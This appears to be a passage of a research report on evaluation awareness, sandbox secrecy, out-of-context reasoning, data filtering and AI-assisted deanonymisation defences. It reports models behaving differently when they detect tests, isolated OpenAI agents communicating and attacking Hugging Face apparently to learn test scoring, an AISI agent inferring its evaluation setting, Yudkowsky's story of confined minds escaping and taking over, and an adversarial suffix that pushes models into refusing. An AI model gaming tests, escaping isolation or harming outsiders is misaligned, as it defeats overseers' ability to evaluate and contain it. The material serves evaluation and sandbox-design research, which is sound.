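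Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its internal signal that a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary combined this with rewriting the prompt to remove test-like wording. On 200 prompts that their small models had classed as tests, suppression alone changed the verdict to real use in 27% of cases, rewriting alone in 48%, and both together in 71%. However, these verdicts are only what the models said about the prompts, and changing them may not change how the models behave. Donnelly and colleagues found that suppression was weakest where the cues were strongest. On MMLU, the share of answers with the § sign fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Heidari and colleagues add that strong interventions can make a model produce empty or garbled text. Weakening the signal only partly can still be informative. If the model then behaves worse, and an equally strong change in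 a random direction has no such effect, its original result was probably too good.

Evaluators can also tell the model that it is in a test. For tests of ability, this has little downside and may encourage the model to do its best. For alignment tests, however, good behaviour under announced observation is weak evidence of how the model behaves in private. Evaluators can partly address this by running the same tasks with and without the announcement and comparing the results. A large difference would show that awareness of the test affects behaviour. A small one would be harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the unannounced test as well. Announcing the test also allows evaluators to state the limits of the exercise. In the AISI replay, a plain prohibition prevented most attacks, when facts about the maintainer had prevented none.

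Companies can also monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But monitoring may reveal a failure only after someone has been harmed, and a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can be misled by the model's excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this second reason. A company can reduce both problems by blocking dangerous actions before they take effect and by having the monitor assess the model's actions rather than its explanations.

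Models can also mistake real use for a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If one task in a thousand is a test, more than 99% of the tasks it classifies as tests will be real. A model that takes more risks when it classifies a task as a test would then take most of those risks with real people. Of these remedies, only monitoring could detect this directly.

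### What secrecy can still achieve

A test is hard to hide from a model because so many cues point to it, but its answers are easier to protect. A model that knows it is being tested still can't infer a randomly chosen password or look up a solution it has no access to. BrowseComp's answers were vulnerable because both the encrypted files and the key were online. Alt is building a set of robot tasks that will stay unpublished, partly because developers could train models to pass public ones.

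Evaluators can also hide a test's purpose when its existence is obvious. The simulated hacking challenges were openly presented as exercises, but the evaluators didn't say that they were watching for attacks on outsiders. Mythos 5 considered this kind of purpose in only 2% of runs, so its behaviour was informative. This approach works less well on newer models, which more often guess that the test concerns alignment.

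Hiding how a test is scored makes it harder for a model to produce only what the grader rewards. This helps in tests of ability, where a model might otherwise satisfy the scoring program without solving the problem. It helps less in alignment tests, because a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test doesn't need to identify which of its actions are scored.

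## Reconstructing facts kept out of the training data or the sandbox

Evaluators can keep a test's answers out of a model's reach, and developers sometimes try to do the same with a whole subject by removing it from the training data. They may also run a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can access and affect, and tell it little about where it is running. In both cases, what remains may contain enough cues for the model to work out what was withheld.

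### A city known only by its distances

Even if developers delete every document that states a dangerous fact, other documents may still contain hints about it. A model that combines such hints is doing out-of-context reasoning, which means using what it learned from training material that is not in its current input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

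While Berglund's training data stated the fact outright, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) whether a model could learn a fact that no document states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. The data gave five cities names such as "City 50337" and described them only by their distances and compass directions from known cities. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away from the hidden one, so no nearby city gave the answer away.

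One distance can't identify a place. If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a ring with a radius of about 3,100 km, centered on the point in the North Atlantic opposite Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the ring to two points, and a third shows which one is correct.

After training on about 5,000 statements per place, each model had to say which city each place was, without any of the statements in its input and without writing out any reasoning. On average, the ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the inferred city to answer a further question, giving 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

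The model probably worked out the cities during training rather than when it was asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the statements in its input essentially failed to identify the cities, although it had far fewer statements to work with and couldn't reason in writing.

The researchers set four other tasks, with mixed results:

| Training data | Hidden fact | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|
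| Single flips of a coin | Whether it lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned towards the right answer |
| Inputs and outputs of a named function | The function's formula | Stated most simple formulas, struggled with more complex ones |
| Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

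The coin result shows how much evidence a model can combine, because telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. But the weak result on unnamed functions matters more for censored training data, because real documents don't attach a label like "City 50337" to a removed fact. The city task was also easy in one respect, since a model that knew only the rough region could name its most famous city and be right.

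Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning a dangerous subject would require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old.

Later work has found the same ability in other forms, though not reliably. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options could report that they were risk-takers. In another experiment, reviewed in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether models that had only read about the behaviour of invented chatbots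 could recognise a chatbot from that behaviour. GPT-4o recognised one of the three chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini recognised none.

A model can also link unrelated facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from tests on five models that correct and false inferences come from the same mechanism, which associates concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. Suppose the training data describes several people who live in Lisbon and keep bees. A model that then learns that someone else lives in Lisbon might correctly infer that they speak Portuguese but wrongly infer that they keep bees. A model that reconstructs a censored subject in this way could therefore get parts of it wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

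### Filtering a whole subject

The best evidence that filtering works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The stronger version deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents used in the last stage and restored the harmless ones.

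The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first removed questions that a model could guess correctly without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

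The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This is still a modest barrier, since the attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset used in their tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

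These results are consistent with the experiment with the cities. Treutlein and colleagues removed one fact but left thousands of precise clues to it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues left few clues because they removed almost everything that touched the subject, including much harmless biology. A developer who deletes only the most dangerous sentences is closer to the first case. Filtering as broadly as in the second case also removes legitimate knowledge from the model.

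The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models might infer more from the clues that a filter misses, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect tended to be larger in bigger models, up to 3 billion parameters. This may be because a bigger model would have learned more from the missing data. However, these models process protein sequences rather than text, and they are far smaller than the leading language models.

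Filtering does not stop a model from using what someone shows it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. The researchers suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could give trusted users' sessions access to a database of the withheld material.

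Filtering also doesn't work equally well for everything a developer might want to remove. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

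### What remained in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability draws on both specific facts, such as known flaws in particular programs, and the general skill of reading code and noticing mistakes. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

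Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor scored 33%. The unrestricted version scored 57.5 points higher, and removing the material took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

There are three possible sources for the ability that remained. The filter may have missed some material, the model may have inferred what was missing from hints, or it may simply have become good enough at programming to find flaws by itself. Each would leave different signs:

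| Source of the remaining ability | Sign to look for | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Material the filter missed | The model knows arbitrary details of past attacks that nobody could deduce | Search the training data, then retrain with a stricter filter |
| Inference from hints | The model knows facts that no training document states | Remove the hints, retrain and see whether the knowledge disappears |
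| General skill | The model does equally well on newly written software | Compare its results with its ordinary debugging ability |

The first explanation is plausible because the model may have learned much of what it knows before the filter was applied. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later stages would not remove what the base had already learned.

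But knowledge left over in the base model can't explain the whole result, since Kimi K3, which scored 33%, would have had it too. The later training must have added something, and Moonshot reports that it involved much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. General skill is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain, though better training may also have taught the model to use attack material it already knew. The scores aren't specific evidence of inference from hints.

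Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Anyone with the weights can settle part of this by running the model on software written after its release, but only Moonshot can search the training data or retrain the model without particular documents.

### What an isolated agent can find out

Sandboxes use two kinds of barrier. A barrier to action prevents the model from doing something, for instance by running it without an internet connection. A barrier to knowledge only prevents it from finding something out, for instance by giving the computer a made-up name. Some measures do both, since a model without a connection can neither send messages nor look anything up. A made-up name stops working as soon as the model guesses the real one, but a model can't get a connection just by understanding why it has none.

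Knowledge barriers are hard to build because an agent needs a working computer, and a working computer contains many cues:

| What the agent can see | What it may suggest |
|---|---|
| Clock and dates on files | How long ago its training ended and when someone set up the machine |
| Computer and user names | The organisation and sometimes the operator |
| Installed software | The expected task and the earliest possible date |
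| Hardware identifiers | The company that rents out the computer |
| No internet connection | Deliberate isolation, perhaps for a test |
| Files and records from other work | Earlier experiments |

Changing one cue may not be enough to hide a fact, because other cues can contradict it. If an operator sets the clock back to 2024 but leaves software from 2026 installed, the agent can tell that the date is wrong and has evidence that someone wanted to mislead it.

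UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of their own sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. The sandbox had no outside connection apart from internal links to the language models the agent ran on. The agent used configuration files and other traces to identify AISI, the cloud provider and the hardware, and it worked out an employee's full name from a username. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes.

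The researchers tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. It also combined what it saw with what it already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Changing the sandbox cannot remove that prior knowledge. AISI adds that stripping out every detail may not help, since an unusually empty computer is also a sign of a test.

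The agent had been told to investigate, so the experiment shows what such an agent can discover rather than what it would look for by itself. An incident at OpenAI that summer gives some evidence of the latter. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at the company examining how OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

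So withholding the information gave the agents a reason to get past the barriers. An agent trained to earn high scores benefits from knowing how the scoring works, and keeping the method secret doesn't remove that incentive. The finding about motive is less certain than the fact that the agents communicated, because it rests on a reconstruction from their transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

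### How much a confined mind could infer

AISI's agent had a whole computer to explore. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the much stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind could infer a great deal about the outside world from very little evidence.

The essay is a story about an Earth whose average inhabitant is far more intelligent than today's. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. The first picture contains 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and the next arrives ten years later. In the meantime, scientists deduce that the first shows a world with different physics, and later pictures confirm most of their theory. After many more pictures, they work out the senders' psychology and conclude that the senders are not very bright. When the senders explain how to reply, the humans talk them into granting internet access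 and take over their world. The whole exchange lasts half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the senders.

The humans represent an AI in a sandbox, and the senders represent the people who built it. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but he argues that it is too far above human performance to be reassuring. In the essay's best-known line, he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple.

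Some arithmetic shows what that claim does and does not mean. At 30 frames a second, the third frame comes a fifteenth of a second after the first. An apple released at the first frame has by then fallen

½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 m

or 2.2 cm. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein for such a fall differ by a fraction of roughly GM ÷ rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That is about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over 2.2 cm, it comes to about 0.015 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom and far too small for a webcam to record.

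The three frames therefore can't show that Einstein was right and Newton wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they could, and allows that Newton's theory might still be the favourite. The apple gives the superintelligence a reason to consider a theory that it could have invented through mathematics alone, but it would need better measurements to find out whether the theory is true. Similarly, a confined model could list every possible design for its sandbox without knowing which one its developers had used.

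Yudkowsky also points out that evidence conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. By the data-processing inequality, thinking about that evidence for longer cannot make it informative about the quantity.

The other limit is computation. The essay's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every theory a computer program could express, gives simpler theories more weight and updates the weights on the evidence. No real computer can do this. Checking just the programs that are 100 bits long, about as much data as a dozen letters, would take some 40,000 years at a billion billion programs a second, and each additional bit doubles the time. Modern encryption relies on this limit. A few pairs of original and encrypted messages may contain enough information to determine the key, but trying every key would take far too long.

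These figures apply to blind search, but intelligent minds use shortcuts. Einstein, for example, did not find general relativity by trying every theory in turn. The amount of computation required therefore protects a secret only if no shortcut exists. That is a reasonable assumption for a well-tested cipher, but not for the name of the company running the sandbox. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence would fall far short of perfect efficiency, but he does not rule out that one could reach it.

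The story also gives the confined humans some generous advantages. They have about 60 billion days to think for every day that passes outside, and the senders of the message are trying to teach them something. A language model has a different advantage. It has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it doesn't have to deduce its captors' psychology from a few pictures. The essay's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a language model than its apple example is.

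### A rule for sandbox design

For most of the story, the humans know a great deal about the senders but cannot act on it. They become dangerous when the senders give them a way to act. A developer who expects a capable model to work out where it is should therefore design a sandbox that stays safe even if the model knows everything about it.

In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a full description of it, and cryptographers have followed this principle since. Only the key has to be secret, and a key is a good secret because it is random and easy to replace. Likewise, a sandbox's safety should never depend on the model not knowing an address, the name of an internal service or that someone is watching. Any passwords that protect the barriers should be random, and the developer should keep them outside the sandbox.

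Hiding other details can still be worthwhile. An employee may not want an agent to know their name, particularly if the agent can contact outside services and might pass it on. Evaluators often have good reason not to reveal that a task is a test. Hiding these details can help with privacy and measurement, but a developer shouldn't count on it to contain the model.

Developers can test whether a sandbox relies on secrecy by giving a team of attackers, human or AI, its complete documentation and asking them to break out of a copy that contains nothing valuable. If the attackers succeed with the documentation but fail without it, the sandbox relies on a secret that a capable model might work out.

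## Removing the cues or refusing the request

A developer can build a sandbox that stays safe even if the model learns everything about it, but someone who posts under a pseudonym needs the information itself to stay secret. They can remove cues from a text or photo before publishing it, or hope that an attacker's model will refuse to help.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs often use software that masks names, email addresses and dates. Li and colleagues tested Presidio, a free masking tool from Microsoft, on the 53 Anthropic interviews in which a web-searching agent had identified the speaker or a small group. GPT-5.4-mini still found the right person in 40 of the masked transcripts. Such software masks only certain types of words, so it doesn't remove a description of an unusual research project.

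Masking hides a trait better when the text reveals it through a name. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested masking by having a language model guess eight traits from Reddit-style texts before and after. Correct guesses of location fell from 59% to 10%, because people usually refer to a town by name. Correct guesses of sex fell only from 89% to 79%, and correct guesses of income didn't fall at all. Masking also left gaps that made the texts hard to read. Masked texts scored 0.37 out of 1 for readability, while every method that rewrote the text scored at least 0.97.

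### Paraphrasing

An AI paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its facts, so it should hide an author's style better than their circumstances. In Shen and colleagues' test, an automatic paraphraser reduced the share of correct guesses about traits only from 65% to 61%.

Rewriting the text was more effective against authorship attribution. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite their texts twice, with instructions to make the author's style less identifiable and preserve the meaning. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each version.

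| Texts | Named from the original | Named after paraphrasing (average of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing did least to hide who wrote papers, probably because it can't change what a paper is about, and Opus 5.5 could often name a co-author from the title and abstract alone. It also did little to hide well-known writers. Of the 34 stories by writers Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the writer of 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 after.

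These results may overstate how well the defence works. The researchers reused their earlier prompt, which didn't tell the attacking model that an AI had reworded the text, so the model had no reason to give less weight to style. They also didn't test the paraphrases on Fable 5.2, their best model at naming authors.

Having an AI write the whole text seems to hide the writer's identity better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of the 770 journal reviews that the detector Pangram labelled as AI-written. But people who have an AI write their reviews may also be less well known, which could explain part of the difference.

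Any rewriting has to happen before publication because, as Desai and colleagues point out, deleting old posts doesn't remove what models have already learned from them.

### Guessing and rewriting in a loop

Robin Staab and colleagues, who ran the first large test of trait guessing on Reddit, later turned the attack into a defence called adversarial anonymisation. One model guesses the writer's traits, and another rewrites the text to make those guesses fail. The process repeats until the guesses fail or it reaches a set number of rounds.

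Here is how the loop might treat an invented sentence:

| Round | Text | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Third night in a row on the maternity ward, then the Metro home to the coast with a stottie." | A midwife near Newcastle, probably a woman |
| 2 | "Third night in a row on the maternity ward, then the Metro home to the coast with a sandwich." | The same, with less certainty about Newcastle |
| 3 | "Third night in a row on the ward, then the train home with a sandwich." | A nurse or doctor, place unknown |
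| 4 | "Third night shift in a row, then the train home with a sandwich." | No confident guess |

Replacing "stottie", the name of a flat, round loaf from north-east England, isn't enough to hide the writer's location, because the text also mentions a Metro that runs to the coast, as Newcastle's does. Removing "maternity" in the next round weakens the model's guesses about both the writer's job and their sex, since it had inferred the sex from the job.

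The loop can hide only what its own guesser can infer, so a stronger attacker may still succeed. It also checks only eight fixed traits, such as age and occupation, but an agent with web search can use any detail on a public page.

Li and colleagues tried to close that second gap with a system called AURA. A model with web search first reads the transcript and adds to the list any other details that might identify this particular speaker. AURA then runs the loop, but only to find the passages that need to change. It masks those passages in the original, generates several sets of replacements and tests each set for leaks. It chooses the set that leaks least, breaking ties by how much content each set preserves.

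To measure how much useful content survived, the researchers used 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking a detail of the speaker's background to something they said. A separate model judged how many pairs a reader could still recover. The table shows how many of the 53 transcripts each attacker matched to the right person.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs still recoverable |
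|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an open-weight model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The detailed prompt specified what the rewriting model should preserve as well as what it should change. Attackers identified about twice as many people from the resulting interviews as from those rewritten with the short prompt. Much of the information that makes an interview useful to researchers also helps attackers identify the speaker.

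AURA protects people better mainly because its list of details is longer. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the original eight traits and used GPT-4.1 for both methods, AURA protected people about as well as the loop, though it kept somewhat more content. AURA also works with open-weight models, so an organisation can rewrite the transcripts on its own computers instead of sending them to an AI company.

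The attackers saw only the rewritten transcripts, but they could guess as many names as they liked, and one correct name counted as a success. Li and colleagues caution that their results don't establish protection against future models. This matters for published text because nobody can withdraw every copy when a better attacker appears.

### Keeping what the writer needs

The final version of the invented sentence would be useless to a midwife who wanted to ask others how they cope with night shifts. Shen and colleagues' method, IntentAnony, tries to keep a text useful by first working out what it is for. It then lists the cues to each trait and limits how much the text may reveal about that trait. It keeps or generalises the cues that serve the writer's purpose and removes the rest. In the midwife's sentence, it would keep the maternity ward and remove the Metro and the stottie.

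On one dataset, IntentAnony protected traits about as well as the original loop and preserved the text better. The attacker's accuracy was 35% with IntentAnony and 37% with the loop, compared with 65% on the unedited text. On SynthPAI, the set of comments by invented people, IntentAnony again preserved the text better but protected traits less, with 41% of guesses correct compared with 33% for the loop. Some correct guesses are expected with IntentAnony because it deliberately leaves some cues in.

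Yan and colleagues argue that rewriting can never fully protect traits with few possible values. An attacker who learns nothing from a text will still guess its writer's sex correctly about half the time. They therefore try to stop the attacker's model from answering at all. Their system, TRACE-RPS, first edits the words that contribute most to a guess, which it finds from an open model's internal attention scores and the model's step-by-step reasoning. It then adds a short string of words to the end of the text. The system finds this string by random search, swapping words in and out to maximise

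J = log P(first word is "I") + β × log P(second word begins a refusal, given "I")

where β sets how much weight the second word gets. A model that begins its answer this way will probably continue with something like "I cannot answer that." On open models, this reduced correct guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Some models, such as Qwen, tend to give an answer even after starting to refuse, so for those the researchers search for a string that pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

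The search requires the model's word probabilities, which the researchers had only for open models, so they could use only the word-level editing for closed models. An attacker who notices the added string can also delete it before asking the question.

### What differential privacy promises

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does, and it achieves this by adding randomness to whatever someone releases. A procedure satisfies it if, for any two possible inputs A and B and any output,

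P(output | A) ≤ e^ε × P(output | B)

A small ε means that inputs A and B produce any given output with nearly the same probability. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds that the input was A rather than B by at most e^ε. This limit holds whatever the attacker's capabilities or other knowledge, so it also holds against better models released later.

Li and colleagues tested DP-MLM, which applies the rule to each word of a text. It randomly replaces words with alternatives suggested by a language model. With ε = 1, one word could multiply the attacker's odds by at most 2.7. The researchers used values of ε from 10 to 140. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 per word, and the limits for successive words multiply, so the method guarantees almost no privacy for a whole interview.

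Even so, the attackers identified nobody at ε = 10, because the interview text had become useless and none of the fact pairs could be recovered. At ε = 140, 59% of the pairs survived, but the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA preserved more pairs than ε = 140 did and let the attackers identify fewer people. An ε small enough to give a meaningful guarantee would require even more randomness than ε = 10.

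Differential privacy is better suited to statistics about many people, where one person's data hardly affects the result. An interview depends entirely on one person, so hiding that person's influence would require hiding the interview's content.

### Editing a photograph

Tools that protect photos from location guessing work in two main ways. Some, such as M-Attack and GeoShield, make small pixel changes across the whole image, calculated to confuse the part of a model that processes pictures. Others edit the objects that give the location away, for example by changing the text on a sign.

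Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, observe that the most telling clue to a photo's location is often small and easy to overlook. In one of their photos, a little floor sign in Khmer script places the scene in Cambodia. Their system uses one agent to list the clues and guess the location, and another to edit the image. After each edit, the system checks that the main objects are unchanged and that the picture still resembles the original. It stops when the first agent can no longer name the right place. If edits aren't enough, it can add pixel changes.

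The evaluation covered 11 combinations of models and methods on photos from 108 countries, excluding photos dominated by a famous landmark. People also rated the quality of the protected images.

| Protection | Correct city, average of all attackers | Correct city, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.3% | |
| M-Attack | 24.5% | 37.3% | 2.63 |
| GeoShield | 19.7% | 33.2% | 2.53 |
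| GeoCloak | 9.9% | 13.8% | 4.43 |

GeoCloak used Gemini-2.5-Pro to plan its edits, so the result for Gemini-3.1-Pro shows that the protection can carry over to a stronger model. Wu and colleagues report that the protection still worked when attackers told the model to look for conflicting clues, processed the image first or trained a model on protected photos. Protecting a photo cost a median of $0.32 and took a median of 8.3 minutes. Users have to give the system the true location, so they must either trust the company that runs the underlying models or host open models themselves.

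A different system with the same name doesn't need the true location. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, had OpenAI's o3 choose one small, informative clue, and used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to redraw that part of the picture. For each photo they made one version with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. They kept whichever version moved o3's guess the furthest. These are o3's results on 172 photos resembling social media posts:

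| Change to the photo | Correct city |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| White patch over the clue | 25.4% |
| Clue removed | 22.1% |
| Clue replaced | 15.4% |
| Misleading clue added | 13.2% |
| Best of the three edits | 9.4% |

Removing a clue does little because the model can rely on the others. In one example, o3 still placed a shopping centre in Columbus, Ohio, after the researchers removed its Tiffany shopfront from the image. When they instead added a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí, the model changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

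The same edited photos also misled seven models that were not used to make them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on cities, for instance, fell from 45% to 12%. The edits were less effective at hiding the country, which GPT-5 still named correctly for 83% of the photos.

In this test, M-Attack was slightly better than GeoCloak at stopping o3 from naming the city, but it badly damaged the pictures. Twenty volunteers judged 98% of the original photos natural, 85% of GeoCloak's and 2% of M-Attack's. Low resolution may explain part of that difference, since the M-Attack version of the example photo was 224 pixels square, while the original was 2048 by 1536.

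*GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also edits clues, and it keeps a list of lessons from earlier successes and failures. Without protection, six models placed between 20% and 30% of everyday photos within 1 km of where they were taken. GeoEdit reduced this to between 2.1% and 3.5%, and GeoShield did nearly as well. When two people compared protected photos with the originals, they preferred GeoEdit's version about 40% of the time and never preferred GeoShield's. All of these GeoShield scores come from teams promoting a competing method, though both teams found that GeoShield visibly harms photos.

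Websites often compress uploaded photos, which could erase subtle pixel changes. GeoEdit's edits survived heavy JPEG compression, with Gemini-2.5's median error falling only from 5,241 to 5,118 km. The paper's comparison with GeoShield on this point is unreliable because GeoShield's starting figure also appears elsewhere as GeoEdit's score against another model.

Just asking an AI to hide the location works less well. When Yan and colleagues had a model write and carry out its own edits without any of these checks, GPT-5.1 still placed 18% of the edited photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 30% of the unedited ones.

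Editing can also make a photo inaccurate, which quality ratings don't measure. An invented plaque may not matter in a holiday picture, but it could mislead buyers in a property advertisement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their method to manipulate the context of a picture.

### When models refuse

Refusals could protect people who never thought to edit anything, but models seldom refuse to name an author. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for under 2% of documents through the API. Agents that search for people seem to refuse no more often. Li and colleagues ran 2,862 attacks on their protected transcripts, and none of the three models refused.

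Refusals also depend on the tool. Fable 5.2 left 323 Reddit comments unanswered in Claude Code, but only 14 through the API. To find out why, Desai and colleagues gave it 500 of the comments through both routes. They used a one-line question and the long prompt from their main tests, which asks for evidence and reasoning before the name. In Claude Code, they replaced the usual system prompt with their own and removed the account's email address.

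| Prompt and route | Right name | Wrong name | Refused | Could not say, or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 443 | 23 |
| Short, API | 157 | 139 | 77 | 127 |
| Long, Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 199 | 10 |
| Long, API | 181 | 299 | 16 | 4 |

The sample has a larger share of writers familiar to the model than the full set does, so the model names more writers correctly than usual. Claude Code prevented most identifications with the short question, but only 36 of the 181 correct ones with the long prompt. The model refused 199 times with the long prompt, but most of the names it withheld would have been wrong.

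That fits the reasons given in the model's refusals. Of its 443 refusals of the short question in Claude Code, 422 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person and only 6 mentioned privacy. If models refuse mainly because they might be wrong, they may refuse less as they become more accurate, even though greater accuracy makes them a greater threat to anonymity.

Developers could train models to refuse more often, as Desai and colleagues suggest. But people have good reasons to ask who wrote something or where a photo was taken. A historian may want to attribute an unsigned essay, an editor may suspect plagiarism, and an investigator may need to work out where footage of an attack was filmed. A model usually can't check who is asking or why. Refusing everyone would block this work, while a determined attacker could switch to an open-weight model and train it to comply.

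Refusals are even harder to apply to an attack that links accounts, because the attacker never has to ask the model to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues' system needs only summaries of posts and comparisons of profiles, which a recruiter matching candidates to jobs might also request. A company could look for suspicious patterns across all the requests from one account, such as thousands of summaries of strangers' posts. That might catch someone searching a whole forum, but someone looking for one user needs only a few requests and could split them among several companies.

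## What a privacy promise can cover

Editing and refusals don't reliably prevent inference, so people often depend on a promise from whoever handles their data. Most of these promises cover what data an organisation collects, what it stores and who it shares the data with. An organisation can control all three, but a model can still infer things from the text it processes.

### Five common promises

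When OpenAI introduced Temporary Chat in 2024, it promised that these conversations would not appear in a user's history, draw on the model's memory or be used to train new models, though it could keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright case also made the company keep chats it would normally have deleted. An incognito mode therefore limits storage and reuse, with exceptions, but not what the model can infer during the conversation. Opus 4.7, for example, named Kelsey Piper in incognito mode with its memory switched off.

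The promise "We do not store your name" covers one field in a database. If the company keeps the conversations, anyone who gets hold of them can try to infer the name later, perhaps with a better model. A company can also treat someone differently without knowing their name. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU privacy regulators, describes websites that send an advertising firm a code derived from each visitor's device, but no names or email addresses. The firm can still follow a visitor from site to site and choose which adverts to show them.

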